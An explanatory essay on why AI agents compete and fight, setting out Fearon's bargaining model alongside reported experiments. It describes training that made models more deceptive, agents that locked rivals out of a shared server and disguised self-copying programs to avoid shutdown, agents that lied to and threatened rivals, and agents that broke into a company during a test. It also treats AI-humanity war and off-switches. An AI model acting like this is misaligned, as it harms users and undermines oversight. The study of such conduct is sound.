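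There is some evidence that relative rewards affect current agents. In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, Kanchi (2026) found that rewarding agents for their lead over a peer made one older model much more willing to harm that peer, while two newer models refused. Anderson expects a subtler problem if developers reward agents in a team for how much each seems to have contributed. An agent could then gain by claiming credit for others' work, or by hiding its own work so that others can't claim it.

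### Moloch's Bargain

Agents that compete for an audience can mislead it, even though they may not be able to directly harm their rivals. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training models to win over an audience makes them more deceptive. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning versions. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the audience said about each version.

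The table gives results for the second method. A model's gain is the number of percentage points by which its win rate against its untrained version exceeds 50%. The last two columns give the share of messages that another model, GPT-4o, flagged as misrepresentation in sales or disinformation in the other settings.

| Setting | Model | Gain | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
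| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, although the prompts included instructions to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, but the product description did not mention the material. Another changed the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Populist rhetoric also increased in the election task, from 26.7% to 29.9% of Qwen's statements and from 23.0% to 25.0% of Llama's.

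The abstract reports these effects as percentage increases, which makes some of them sound larger than they are. For sales and elections, it also pairs a gain from one model or training method with a harm from another. Llama's 14% rise in misrepresentation is about three or four more pitches out of 1,024. Qwen's disinformation on social media nearly tripled, which is more worrying. But Llama won more readers on social media while spreading less disinformation, so models can succeed without becoming more deceptive. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive but were barely more successful.

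The results also depend on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, income and other demographic facts instead of short biographies. The models still learned to win, and populism and misrepresentation still rose. Election disinformation did not change on average across models and methods, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

El and Zou tested only one result on real people. Participants preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to its win rate with simulated customers. This shows that the gain in persuasion carries over to people, at least for sales. The test didn't measure whether deception would remain profitable, because nobody received a disappointing product, returned it or warned other buyers. El and Zou suggest that real users may punish false claims. They also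 point out that simulated customers will become more realistic as people let AI assistants do their shopping.

### Who gets attention on Moltbook

Moltbook provides much more data on AI agents and attention, though the data are messier. A later edition of *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* covers 4.2 million posts by about 185,000 active agents during the site's first eight months, up to October 2026. Posts with at least 100 comments made up 0.49% of the total but drew about 62% of all comments. Discussion on most posts stopped within hours. The number of agents active each week also fell, from a peak of about 124,000 to less than a tenth of that.

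Upvotes were even more concentrated than posting. Price and colleagues measured both with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one member of a large group has everything. In the first twelve days, the coefficient was 0.601 for posts and 0.992 for upvotes. Accounts that joined early had far more upvotes, but they also had more time to collect them. Only about 1% of commenting relationships went both ways.

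Moltbook's pattern of a few huge successes and many unread posts could arise even among agents that don't care about attention, though it looks like a fierce contest for it. The feed can rank posts by score, so a post with a few early votes gets seen more and collects more votes. Human sites with similar designs show the same pattern. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) even raises the possibility that posting on Moltbook is an "as-if performance" with little real social exchange behind it.

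It is also unclear how much of the activity came from agents acting on their own. About 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents registered early on, an average of 88 each. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) classified 9,838 agents by how regularly they posted. It judged 15.3% to be autonomous and 54.8% to be under human influence, and left 29.9% unclassified. These are shares of agents, so the share of posts that people prompted could be higher or lower. Regular timing is also an imperfect test of autonomy. An agent that wakes every four hours but posts only when it finds something interesting would look human-influenced, while an agent that posts on a regular schedule could be posting exactly what a person told it to say.

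Some of the competition for attention clearly came from humans. Li found that four accounts, posting within a second of each other, produced 32% of all comments before the site intervened and 0.5% afterward. People have long flooded forums to get noticed, and running agents makes this easier.

### Status and war among states

The evidence that rivalry over status can lead to violence comes from human societies. In *Fighting for Status* (2017), the political scientist Jonathan Renshon argued that states are more likely to start conflicts when they have less status than they think they deserve. He measured a state's status by the diplomats other states sent to it, giving more weight to those from high-status states. He compared this with the state's military and economic strength, and with the standing of the states it was most likely to see as peers. In data going back to the early nineteenth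 century, states whose status fell further short of their strength were more likely to start wars and lesser military disputes.

This is a correlation, and strong states with few foreign embassies may differ from others in ways that also make them warlike. For example, an aggressive government may have few embassies because its neighbours already distrust it. Renshon therefore added experiments and historical cases, including Germany before the First World War. In one experiment, political and military leaders who had been led to worry about losing status were more willing to keep investing in a failing course of action. That supports his account of how leaders think, although a decision in an experiment is very different from a decision to go to war.

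Renshon also claimed that fighting raises a state's status, because states that start or win conflicts tend to rise in diplomatic rank afterwards. Steven Ward (2020) re-examined that relationship and disputed it. Jonathan Mercer, in *The Illusion of International Prestige* (2017), argued that leaders overrate the prestige they gain from victory, since other states rarely grant it. If the critics are right, leaders may still fight for status, but they are making a mistake. An AI agent that wanted status only as a means to other goals would have reason not to fight for it once it knew that fighting didn't raise its standing. An agent trained to value its lead over others might still attack, because a rival's losses would widen that lead even if nobody admired the agent for winning.

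## When competition turns into fighting

Fighting over a prize destroys part of it, so the rivals could both do better by agreeing to divide it instead. Competition alone therefore can't explain why they fight. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked what stops rational leaders from reaching such an agreement when they know in advance that war will harm both sides. Most theory about conflict between AI systems builds on his answer.

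Fearon set aside wars that begin because leaders misjudge their situation, or because leaders benefit from a war while soldiers and citizens suffer for it. Software agents can fight for the same reasons. An agent can misjudge its situation and end up in a fight, and an agent rewarded only for finished jobs loses nothing when its sabotage damages someone else's cluster. The theory below covers the harder case, in which each side reasons well and bears its own losses from fighting.

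### The bargaining range

Suppose agents A and B both want control of a cluster, worth 1 to each of them. If they fight, A wins full control with probability *p*, and otherwise B does. Whoever wins, A loses c_A by fighting and B loses c_B. A therefore expects *p* − c_A from a fight, and B expects 1 − *p* − c_B.

Now suppose they agree that A gets a share *x* and B gets the rest. A prefers this to fighting if *x* is above *p* − c_A. B prefers it if 1 − *x* is above 1 − *p* − c_B, which means that *x* is below *p* + c_B. So both sides prefer any share between

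*p* − c_A and *p* + c_B.

The bargaining range is the set of splits that both sides prefer to fighting. If A's chance of winning, *p*, is 0.6 and each side's cost of fighting is 0.1, A expects 0.5 from fighting and B expects 0.3, so the range for A's share runs from 0.5 to 0.7. Its width is always c_A + c_B, the total amount that fighting would destroy. A difference in strength moves the range but doesn't close it. If *p* were 0.9, the range would run from 0.8 to 1, and B would get very little, but both sides would still prefer a deal.

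There is less room for agreement when each side would lose little by fighting. If each agent lost only 0.01 by resorting to sabotage, the range would shrink to between 0.59 and 0.61, and a small error about *p* could lead either side to reject a fair offer. This matters for software, which risks no soldiers and may lose very little by attacking.

### When one side has something to hide

Suppose a fight would cost B either 0.05 or 0.25, and only B knows which. A makes a single demand, and B either accepts it or fights. With *p* still at 0.6 and A's own cost at 0.1, A's results are as follows.

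| A's demand | If fighting costs B 0.05 | If fighting costs B 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | B accepts, A gets 0.65 | B accepts, A gets 0.65 |
| 0.85 | B fights, A expects 0.5 | B accepts, A gets 0.85 |

If A thinks the high cost has probability *q*, it expects 0.85*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*) from the larger demand. This is more than the safe 0.65 when *q* is above 3/7, or about 43%. At *q* = 1/2, A expects 0.675 from demanding 0.85, so it makes that demand and accepts an even chance of a fight. The demand is not a mistake, even if a fight follows.

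A can't avoid the risk by asking how much B would lose by fighting. B would say it would lose little whether or not this was true, since that answer would get it a better offer, so A would learn nothing. Fearon gives the example of July 1914, when Russian officials told Germany that they would not tolerate an attack on Serbia. German leaders discounted the warnings because Russia would have had reason to give them even if it were bluffing. To be believed, a state has to do something that a less determined state would avoid, such as mobilising troops, and those actions can make war more likely.

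Proof would work better than talk. If B could prove what a fight would cost it, a B with low costs would lose nothing by doing so, and A could take silence as a sign of high costs. A would then demand 0.65 from a B with low costs and 0.85 from a B with high costs, and there would be no fight. However, A would get the whole benefit. Without proof, if A thinks high costs are only 40% likely, it makes the safe demand of 0.65, and a B with high costs keeps 0.35. With proof, the same B would keep only 0.15, so it has reason to prefer a world in which nobody can verify the costs of a fight.

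Parties may also hide their strength because revealing it would reduce it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence and a good plan of attack, but explaining the plan to the Russians would have helped them counter it. An AI agent that knows a way into its rival's storage has the same problem, because demonstrating it would show the rival what to fix.

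When two sides disagree about their chances of winning, there may be no settlement that both would accept. Suppose A thinks it would win with probability 0.8, B puts A's chance at 0.4, and each would lose 0.1 of the prize's value by fighting. A then wants at least 0.7 of the prize, and B will concede at most 0.5. Fearon, following the economist John Harsanyi, argues that such disagreements must come from private information, because fully rational parties with the same information would reach the same estimate. That is doubtful for AI systems. Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, points out that two systems can start from different assumptions about other agents because of random details of their training. No rule of rationality determines which starting point is correct, and the differences may persist despite a good deal of evidence.

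Private information makes war possible but doesn't determine when it happens. In *War Is in the Error Term*, the political scientist Erik Gartzke argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining a particular war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. The example above supports his argument, because when A demands 0.85, the outcome depends on a fact about B that A and outside observers can only guess at. So the model may help estimate how often agents will fight under given conditions, but it is much less useful for predicting a particular fight.

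Private information also explains short wars better than long ones. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) reports that of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. After a few years of fighting, each side usually knows the other's strength and determination well, so something else must keep the war going. Software agents can exchange thousands of moves in an hour, so fights caused by private information should end quickly. A long one would suggest that the agents couldn't trust each other to keep a deal.

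### When a deal will not last

Suppose A and B now know everything about each other. The cluster produces 1 unit of value in each of four periods. If they fight today, A wins with probability 0.6, but B is about to install a better model, which will reduce A's chance to 0.2. Each side loses 0.1 units once if they fight, and the winner keeps the cluster for all remaining periods.

If A fights now, it expects 0.6 × 4 − 0.1 = 2.3. If it waits, it can get at most the whole unit in the first period. From the second period on, B could fight for the remaining three units and expect 0.8 × 3 − 0.1 = 2.3, so it won't settle for less, which leaves at most 0.7 for A. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.7 to A, less than the 2.3 it expects from fighting now, so A attacks.

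Both sides would prefer a deal that gave A 0.6 of a unit in every period. A would get 2.4 and B would get 1.6, which is more than the 1.5 that B expects from a fight today. B would be willing to promise this. But once it had the better model, keeping the promise would bring it only 1.2 over the last three periods, while fighting would bring it 2.3. A can foresee this, so it cannot trust the promise. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later have reason to break it and cannot bind itself. Fearon stresses that the declining side in such a case attacks because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it does not fear a later attack.

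Powell shows that several kinds of commitment problem have the same structure. Bargaining fails when the amount the rising side could secure by fighting grows, from one period to the next, by more than peace would save. In the example, the amount B could secure grows from 1.5 to 2.3, a rise of 0.8, while peace saves only the 0.2 that would be lost in a fight. If B's upgrade reduced A's chance only to 0.4, the rise would be 0.2, and A would have no reason to attack as long as it received the whole first unit.

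The speed of the change matters as much as its size. Suppose A's chance fell from 0.6 to 0.2 in three equal steps. In the second period it would still be about 0.47, and B could secure only 1.5 of the remaining three units by fighting. A could then get up to 2.5 in peace, more than the 2.3 it expects from attacking. The rising side can also make itself safer by growing more slowly. Fearon notes that European states did something similar when a state that had gained territory compensated others to keep the balance. In the cluster, B could postpone its upgrade or give A some hardware, but postponing reassures A only if A can verify it.

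A large advantage to whoever attacks first creates a commitment problem even when power isn't shifting. Suppose two rivals, A and B, are competing for something, and fighting would cost each of them 0.1 of its value. A wins with probability 0.75 if it strikes first and 0.45 if B does. A then needs a share of at least 0.65 to refrain from attacking, but B will concede no more than 0.55. Both would prefer a peaceful 60–40 split to a war in which each was equally likely to strike first, but either could gain by breaking the truce. In general, no peaceful division is self-enforcing if the first-strike advantage (here 0.3) is larger than the combined costs of fighting (here 0.2).

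Fearon illustrates first-strike advantages with two gunslingers who would each like to shoot the other in the back. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help them, because the one who is killed can't retaliate. Fearon doubts that such advantages have often been large enough to cause a war by themselves, even in 1914, and thinks they usually make other causes more dangerous by narrowing the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war. The advantage could be larger for software if one agent can change the passwords before the other reacts. But an agent with secure backups can be restored and retaliate.

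Fearon accepts that prizes that can't be divided, such as first place in a ranking, could in principle cause a war, but points out that parties can take turns, pay each other, or draw lots. Sicilian Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out building contracts. Powell goes further and argues that even for such prizes, the real obstacle is always commitment. In the first example, a draw that A wins with probability 0.6 is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, which is better for both than fighting. But if B loses the draw, it has nothing, and a fight is still worth 0.3 to it. B is then tempted to fight, as the loser of an election is, so the draw prevents a fight only if something makes the loser accept the result.

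### When both sides make reasonable demands

Two agents can also end up fighting because each has committed to a demand that the other has committed to refuse. Suppose A and B can each commit to a modest or a tough demand before learning the other's choice. The numbers below are shares of the cluster, with the usual losses if they fight.

| | B is modest | B is tough |
|---|---|---|
| **A is modest** | A 0.60, B 0.40 | A 0.55, B 0.45 |
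| **A is tough** | A 0.65, B 0.35 | They fight: A expects 0.50, B expects 0.30 |

All three peaceful outcomes lie within the bargaining range. If A thinks B is more likely than not to be modest, A does better by being tough, and the same holds for B. When both think so, they fight, even though each knows exactly how strong the other is and how much fighting would hurt it. Each can also keep any promise it makes, but this ability to bind itself causes the fight rather than preventing it.

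The order of moves matters too. If A commits to the tough demand first and B sees this, B does better by giving in, which gets it 0.35 instead of 0.30. Each side therefore has reason to commit first, and researchers call the result a commitment race. The race is dangerous because an agent that hurries commits when it knows least about its rival, and may not notice that the rival has already committed.

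An agent may hold a tough position without seeing it as tough, because its idea of what is fair differs from the other side's. Torges compares this to cultural differences in the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Western university students offer 42–48% on average, but averages in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. Two AI systems trained by separate developers might differ in the same way, since each learns to reach agreement only with the partners it meets in training. Some studies also find less cooperation between people from different cultures, but Torges treats this as weak evidence, because distrust of strangers could explain it equally well.

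Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a way to limit the damage, which they call a safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, and a safe one does so whatever the agents would otherwise have done. For instance, the owners of A and B could agree in advance that if their agents' demands clash, a random draw with the same odds will replace the sabotage. A would then expect 0.6 from a clash instead of 0.5, and B 0.4 instead of 0.3.

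However, making the clash harmless also makes tough demands more attractive. With these new numbers, each agent does best by being tough whatever the other does. The agents therefore have to bargain as if the fight were still real, and each side has to be sure that the other's agent is doing so. Surrogate goals apply the same idea to threats. A developer could build an AI that treats a threat to do something harmless, such as simulating clouds, as seriously as a threat against its overseer. If someone carried out the harmless threat, nobody would be hurt. Clifton acknowledges that the published version of safe Pareto improvements relies on strong abilities to make commitments and disclose information, which agents in conflict may lack.

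### A list of causes

Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* combines these failures into a list that he believes is complete for agents that maximise expected utility, apart from a few implausible cases. His argument is informal, and he includes two unlikely causes to make the list complete.

| Cause | Why the agents miss an outcome that both prefer |
|---|---|
| Private information | One side can't or won't reveal its strength or its costs |
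| Commitment problem | One side would later break the deal |
| Indivisible prize | The agents can neither divide the prize nor draw lots for it |
| Bad equilibrium | Each expects the other to fight, and both are right |
| Miscoordination | The agents guess wrongly about each other's demands |
| Fear of punishment | One side thinks the other may punish agents that try to cooperate |

This list covers only fights that both agents would rather have avoided. Clifton separately discusses preferences that make an agent mind fighting less or even want it. An unforgiving agent might prefer to punish its rival forever rather than accept a settlement it thinks unfair. Spite, which relative scoring can encourage, is another. Clifton considers it unlikely that an agent would see no downside at all in conflict, but milder versions of these preferences narrow the bargaining range and so make every other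 cause more dangerous.

A taste for risk can by itself eliminate the bargaining range. Suppose A values a share *x* at *x*², so that half the cluster is worth only a quarter as much to it as the whole. Fighting is still worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A, but A now needs a share of about 0.71 to match that value, and B will concede only 0.7. Powell's argument about lotteries still applies, because A would prefer a lottery with a 60% chance of winning the whole cluster, worth 0.6, to a fight with the same odds, worth 0.5.

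Today's AI agents don't maximise anything that consistently, so confusion and bad instructions can also lead them to fight. These causes may become rarer as agents improve, but the ones in the table may not, because they can affect even agents that make no reasoning errors.

### Could more capable systems avoid these traps?

More capable AI systems might find it much easier than states do to trust each other, because they can show each other their code, whereas a government has no such way to show a rival what it intends. In the original cluster example, neither agent could safely share, because attacking a peaceful rival gained an agent more hours than sharing. Suppose each agent can read the other's code and neither can change its own afterward. A could run a program that shares if B's code will share in return, and otherwise commits sabotage. If B runs the same program, both get 50 hours.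 If B runs a program that always attacks, it gets 30 hours instead of 80, because A's program detects the attack in B's code and responds with sabotage. Sharing is then an equilibrium even without an operator to impose fines.

Agents could allow this kind of inspection and still keep their secrets. Clifton describes agents that make copies of themselves and let the copies examine one another. The copies report back only what the agents need to reach a deal, so neither side learns the other's weaknesses. The agents could also build a joint successor, a new system designed to carry out their treaty. In the four-period example, A and B could hand the cluster to a successor that gives A 0.6 of a unit each period. B couldn't break the deal after its upgrade, because it would no longer control the cluster.

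Clifton gives several reasons why advanced systems might still fight. They may become able to do great damage before they can inspect each other or design trustworthy successors, and a system that pauses to make itself more transparent may fall behind a rival that doesn't. Some limits on inspection may also be permanent. If the only way to learn how a very complex system would act is to simulate it in many situations, inspection could take too much computation, and the inspecting side would still have to verify that it had seen the real system. People already can't reliably predict how a language model will behave by reading the billions of numbers that make it up.

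Even if inspection worked perfectly, agents could still make incompatible commitments, because they may have to commit before they know what others have committed to. Clifton suggests that agents could add a rule, such as holding a second round of bargaining whenever their first commitments clash. That would help, but the agents would need compatible rules for the second round.

Partial progress towards perfect commitment and disclosure could make things worse, even though fully achieving them would prevent many fights. An agent that can commit itself a little more reliably can make more believable threats as well as more believable promises. Clifton warns that such agents might make threats more often and have to carry some of them out.

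Building a joint successor also requires the agents to agree on its goals. Every division between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than fighting, but A does best with a successor that gives it 0.7, and B does best with one that gives A 0.5. Torges points out that the agents would have the same trouble choosing a fair bargaining procedure, because each procedure favours one side. Highly capable systems might settle this by reasoning together about what is fair, but their training may not make them willing to.

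Torges therefore suggests that human developers should make these agreements early, while they are still unsure which arrangement would favour them. They could train their systems to bargain in compatible ways, or build a single system together. If one developer is clearly ahead, the others can adapt to its choice, but in a close race each may commit to its own design before seeing the others'. A single system would also concentrate power, and people would lose whatever protection they get when AI systems check one another.

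### Is war between advanced systems inevitable?

A. Nobody, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that war between highly advanced AI systems is close to certain. The writer reasons that such a system could destroy a rival in one sudden strike, so the safest course is to strike first. Some systems might prefer to cooperate, but a single system built to destroy the others would force all of them to attack first.

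The part about sudden strikes follows from the bargaining model if the advantage of striking first is large enough. But A. Nobody concedes that a capable system would keep backups and run in many places, and that an attacker might wait until it could find every copy. If copies are easy to keep hidden, the attacker may never be able to find them all.

The claim about a single rogue system is weaker. In the earlier example of distrust, where a one-sided attack yielded 45 hours, sabotage was the better choice only if the chance of being attacked was above one in five. One rogue in a hundred possible rivals wouldn't be enough. The threshold falls if a successful attack destroys the victim for good. If an agent caught off guard would lose a further 1,000 hours of future work, and attacking first would prevent that loss, sabotage is the better choice once the chance of an attack is above about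 one in 200. So a rare danger can justify a first strike, but only if the loss would be enormous, striking first protects the attacker, and no one else retaliates.

A known rogue also gives the other systems a reason to work together. If system A spends its resources destroying a peaceful system B, A will be weaker and have no ally when it faces the rogue. The writer A. Nobody compares the situation to nuclear weapons, which spread because no state could rely on the others to do without them. But that history is weak evidence that war is inevitable. The weapons produced an arms race, and the states that had them have so far not fought a nuclear war with each other.

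The opposite view is that powerful rivals mostly avoid each other or find mutual benefit. In one of many examples from nature, gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves hunt rodents among their herds, and the wolves generally leave the young monkeys alone. Criminal gangs often divide territory instead of fighting over all of it, because each fight drains their resources. An AI system might similarly need fewer resources to build a new source of energy than to seize one that a rival defends.

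These examples show that conflicting interests need not lead to war, but not how likely peace is between AI systems. Many animals leave each other alone because they want different things, whereas AI systems may want the same computing power. The examples also leave out rivals that no longer exist. Even indifference can be deadly, as it has been for rainforest species whose habitat people wanted for other purposes. In the bargaining model, peace is easier to maintain when defences are strong, power shifts slowly and agents can verify each other's claims. There is little evidence yet about how far these conditions will hold.

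### Goldstein on war between AI and humanity

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the bargaining model to conflict between AI systems and humanity. He considers systems with roughly human-level power whose goals conflict with ours, since much weaker systems would pose little threat and much stronger ones would have no need to bargain. He argues that several common causes of war would be unusually strong in this case.

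Humans and AI systems would find it hard to agree on who would win a war between them. Test scores can't be converted into odds of victory, there have been no earlier wars of this kind, and people can't see how an AI system reaches its plans. Goldstein also expects humans to be overconfident. People who think of AI systems only as tools may assume they would certainly win and see no reason to offer a deal.

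Goldstein also expects AI systems to keep gaining power, perhaps in sudden jumps. This would create the same commitment problem as in the four-period example, with humanity as the declining side. Some possible compromises would also shift the balance of power. AI systems would be weaker in every later negotiation if they accepted an off-switch, and stronger if people let them improve themselves even a little. Neither side could easily trust the other to stop at the agreed point.

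His remaining cause is about how far a war would spread once it began. He borrows the idea of focal points from the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that enemies can limit a war without an explicit agreement by stopping at lines both recognise, such as a coastline or the use of nuclear weapons. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Holding back is then the better choice only if the other side is more than 50% likely to do the same. AI systems may have no cities, civilians or territory, so the familiar lines might do little to limit a war between them.

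Goldstein's remedies follow from these causes. He proposes measuring AI capabilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and creating more similarities between AI systems and people, possibly by giving AI systems their own territory. He also suggests giving them a part in democratic institutions. Limiting growth fits the model well, because slower shifts in power leave more room for a deal. Giving AI systems territory is riskier, since it might create a clear boundary but would also give them resources to fight with.

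Goldstein's conclusions don't transfer directly to rivalry between AI systems. Power shifts could be just as severe, since one developer's new model can suddenly overtake another's. But focal points may be easier to find for copies of one model, which tend to make the same choices and so might easily recognise the same stopping point in a dispute. Agents from different developers may have less in common, and in that case Goldstein's worry about focal points would apply to them too.

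## What AI agents do when their goals are incompatible

Theory explains why rivals might fight even when a deal would suit both, but it doesn't establish whether agents built on today's models do fight, or how they stop. Anthropic tested both questions in August 2026 by giving copies of one model conflicting orders.

### Three agents and one program

Three copies of a Claude model each received an order to rewrite the same Python program in a different language (Rust, Go and TypeScript in the episodes Anthropic quotes). The program was a backend, the server-side part of an application, and in practice only one version could be in service at a time. Each copy had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), and the program ran on a fourth machine that all three could change. At first, no copy knew the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model.

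Each agent was only obeying its own order, which the others couldn't see. An agent presumably discovered its rivals when its own version stopped running and another appeared in its place. A server fault or a colleague with different instructions could have caused this, but agents on every model quickly assumed that somebody was obstructing them on purpose.

The three incompatible orders were enough to start a sustained exchange of attacks, which counts as a small war between software agents. The agents locked each other out of the shared machine, ran programs that kept shutting down a rival's work, and disguised their own programs so that rivals would leave them alone. Some of these programs copied themselves.

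Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups. It counted an episode as settled by force when an agent locked the others out, by passivity when all but one refused to continue, and by truce when all three agreed on a way to stop. The remaining episodes never settled. One agent running on Mythos Preview considered revoking its rivals' access and called the idea "very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues", but worried that the alternative was an endless fight that would leave the program unusable.

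Mythos 5, the newest model in the experiment, reached a truce in 98% of its 120 episodes. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Episodes with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. In many of the episodes that ended in a truce, the agents worked out that their rivals had conflicting orders and meant no harm. They apologised in notes left with the code, removed their harmful programs, and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had not.

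The 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was. Agents on both Mythos models often locked the others out before negotiating, and Anthropic counts an episode as a truce if the winner then gave back the access it had taken. On a real server, the lockout would already have interrupted other people's work. It may also have affected the terms of the truce, because an agent without access has little to bargain with.

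### Why some agents stopped fighting

Anthropic suspects that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 kept fighting because they repeatedly failed to consider what the other agents were trying to do. It doesn't think greater ability is enough to fix this, since a more capable agent can also use force sooner. Anderson expects that as developers reward agents more aggressively in training for finishing tasks, smaller mistakes in the agents' instructions could start conflicts, even in settings meant to be cooperative.

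Some evidence suggests that training can produce or remove such behaviour. After Anthropic trained Claude on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents, Claude began lying to and threatening rivals in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated contest between vending businesses. Anderson reports that these behaviours disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8's better record in the language experiment may therefore owe as much to changes in training as to greater ability. It's hard to separate the two with five models from one developer.

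Anthropic also designed the experiment to produce a clash, giving the agents contradictory orders and enough control of the server to lock each other out. A real company could prevent much of this by giving one person the authority to choose the language and by limiting what each agent can do to the others.

But a similar fight has broken out by accident. Hacker News' *System Card*, a discussion thread from the release of Mythos 5, quotes Anthropic's account of agents that were solving mathematics problems. A faulty set-up sometimes started several of them in the same folder, with shared files and a shared limit on requests. Many agents shut down others in their folder, and used disguises and decoys to avoid being shut down themselves. Their goals didn't conflict, so they were competing only for the resources they needed to pursue them.

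The model in that incident was the same one that reached a truce in 98% of the language episodes. Anthropic had seen only one such case, so it is impossible to say how common they are. The result may have differed because some of the agents didn't realize they had a rival to negotiate with. They wrongly thought that words in their reasoning had triggered a safety filter, which was stopping their work.

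### Tournaments and their losers

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute with a tournament, agreeing to compare how well the program performed in each language and let the winner take over the code. One Rust agent reasoned that an objective test would be constructive, that Rust would probably win it, and that proposing it was "self-serving but genuinely principled". In private reasoning, one agent warned itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping", meaning choosing a measure because it gives the answer one wants. The Go and TypeScript agents lost and gave up their claims.

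A tournament resembles the lotteries that Fearon and Powell discuss for prizes that rivals can't divide. Powell worried that the loser would fight anyway. The agents that lost this tournament did not fight on, although nobody was there to enforce the result. Their restraint is encouraging, but it could reflect a habit of politeness that Claude models share, and an agent from another developer might have resumed the fight.

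Agreement doesn't solve the separate problem of a rigged choice of test. Suppose each user values a version in the language they chose at 1 and any other version at 0. A fair draw is then worth 1/3 to each. A speed test that Rust wins nine times in ten is worth 0.9 to the Rust user and 0.05 to each of the others. If the alternative is a fight that leaves no working program, the other two agents do better by accepting the speed test. All three can therefore agree to it, even though two of them should much prefer a draw. The agent that proposes a procedure first has an advantage, unless the others think to make a counter-offer.

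When the agents settled their conflict with a speed test, two of the three users didn't get what they had asked for, and they had no say in the test. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a blog post on the experiment, raises this problem in its title. A user might have wanted TypeScript because the rest of the team could read it, which a speed test doesn't measure. When agents stood down and called for a human instead, the users lost some time but could still decide. Anthropic's truce figure combines both outcomes, so it doesn't show how often people kept control.

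Anderson thinks it matters how readily agents abandon their own task for one that a group gives them. An agent that never gives way may fight, but one that gives way too easily may join in something worse. He cites OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face while they were supposed to be taking a test. One reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing the same. Training agents to resist this kind of influence could make them more stubborn about their goals, and therefore harder for people to correct.

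### When copies defect together

Copies of one model can also ruin a cooperative arrangement by all abandoning it at once. Anthropic had agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which they could talk to each other. They all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which greatly reduced their rewards.

The original cluster example shows how the loss arises. In each round, both agents get 50 hours if they share and 30 if they sabotage each other, while an agent that sabotages the other one-sidedly gets 80. Suppose agents A and B play ten rounds, and each plans to share for five and then sabotage the other. In round six, each expects 80 hours and gets 30. If neither goes back to sharing, each finishes with 400 hours instead of the 500 it would have had by sharing throughout.

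Two copies of the same model in the same position will probably make the same choice. An agent that took this into account would see that it was really choosing between 50 hours and 30, whereas against a stranger it might have reason to hope for 80. Anthropic's agents evidently didn't reason this way, even though they could talk to each other. Anthropic didn't publish the payoffs or the number of rounds for their game, so the size of the loss is unknown.

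The same uniformity appeared in harmless tasks. When Anthropic asked each agent in a swarm to create something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer, which calculates how light falls in an image, or a compiler, which translates computer code. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claudes. It's unclear whether variety would have made the language dispute better or worse. Different models might not all attack at once, but they might find it harder to recognise each other's peace offers.

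### Staying out of each other's way

The swarms that Anthropic asked to build a computer game had a common goal, so their clashes came from depending on each other's work. The game was a text-based fantasy world played in a browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine and access to a shared forum and code store. To add work to the game, an agent opened a pull request, a proposal to merge its changes into the main version.

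With 80 agents in the swarm, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 of these requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but few were merged. The share merged fell as swarms grew from 10 agents to 80, most steeply for these two models. Newer models merged most of their requests, and all except Sonnet 5 did so by keeping to their own files.

Anthropic measured this separation with a code-sharing score. For each file an agent worked on, Anthropic took the fraction that other agents had written, then averaged these fractions, giving more weight to files where the agent had written more. For example, an agent that wrote 80% of one file and 20% of another scores 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. An agent that never touches a shared file scores 0. The median agent on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview had a low score.

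Assigning agents to set teams or appointing one as chief executive made little difference to the finished games, which were all bad. They ran too fast for people and had interfaces that nobody could follow. Merging changes without conflict evidently isn't enough to make a good product. Working in separate files also keeps agents from fighting only if they can pursue their goals separately. The three agents in the language experiment couldn't do that, because they all had orders to replace the same program.

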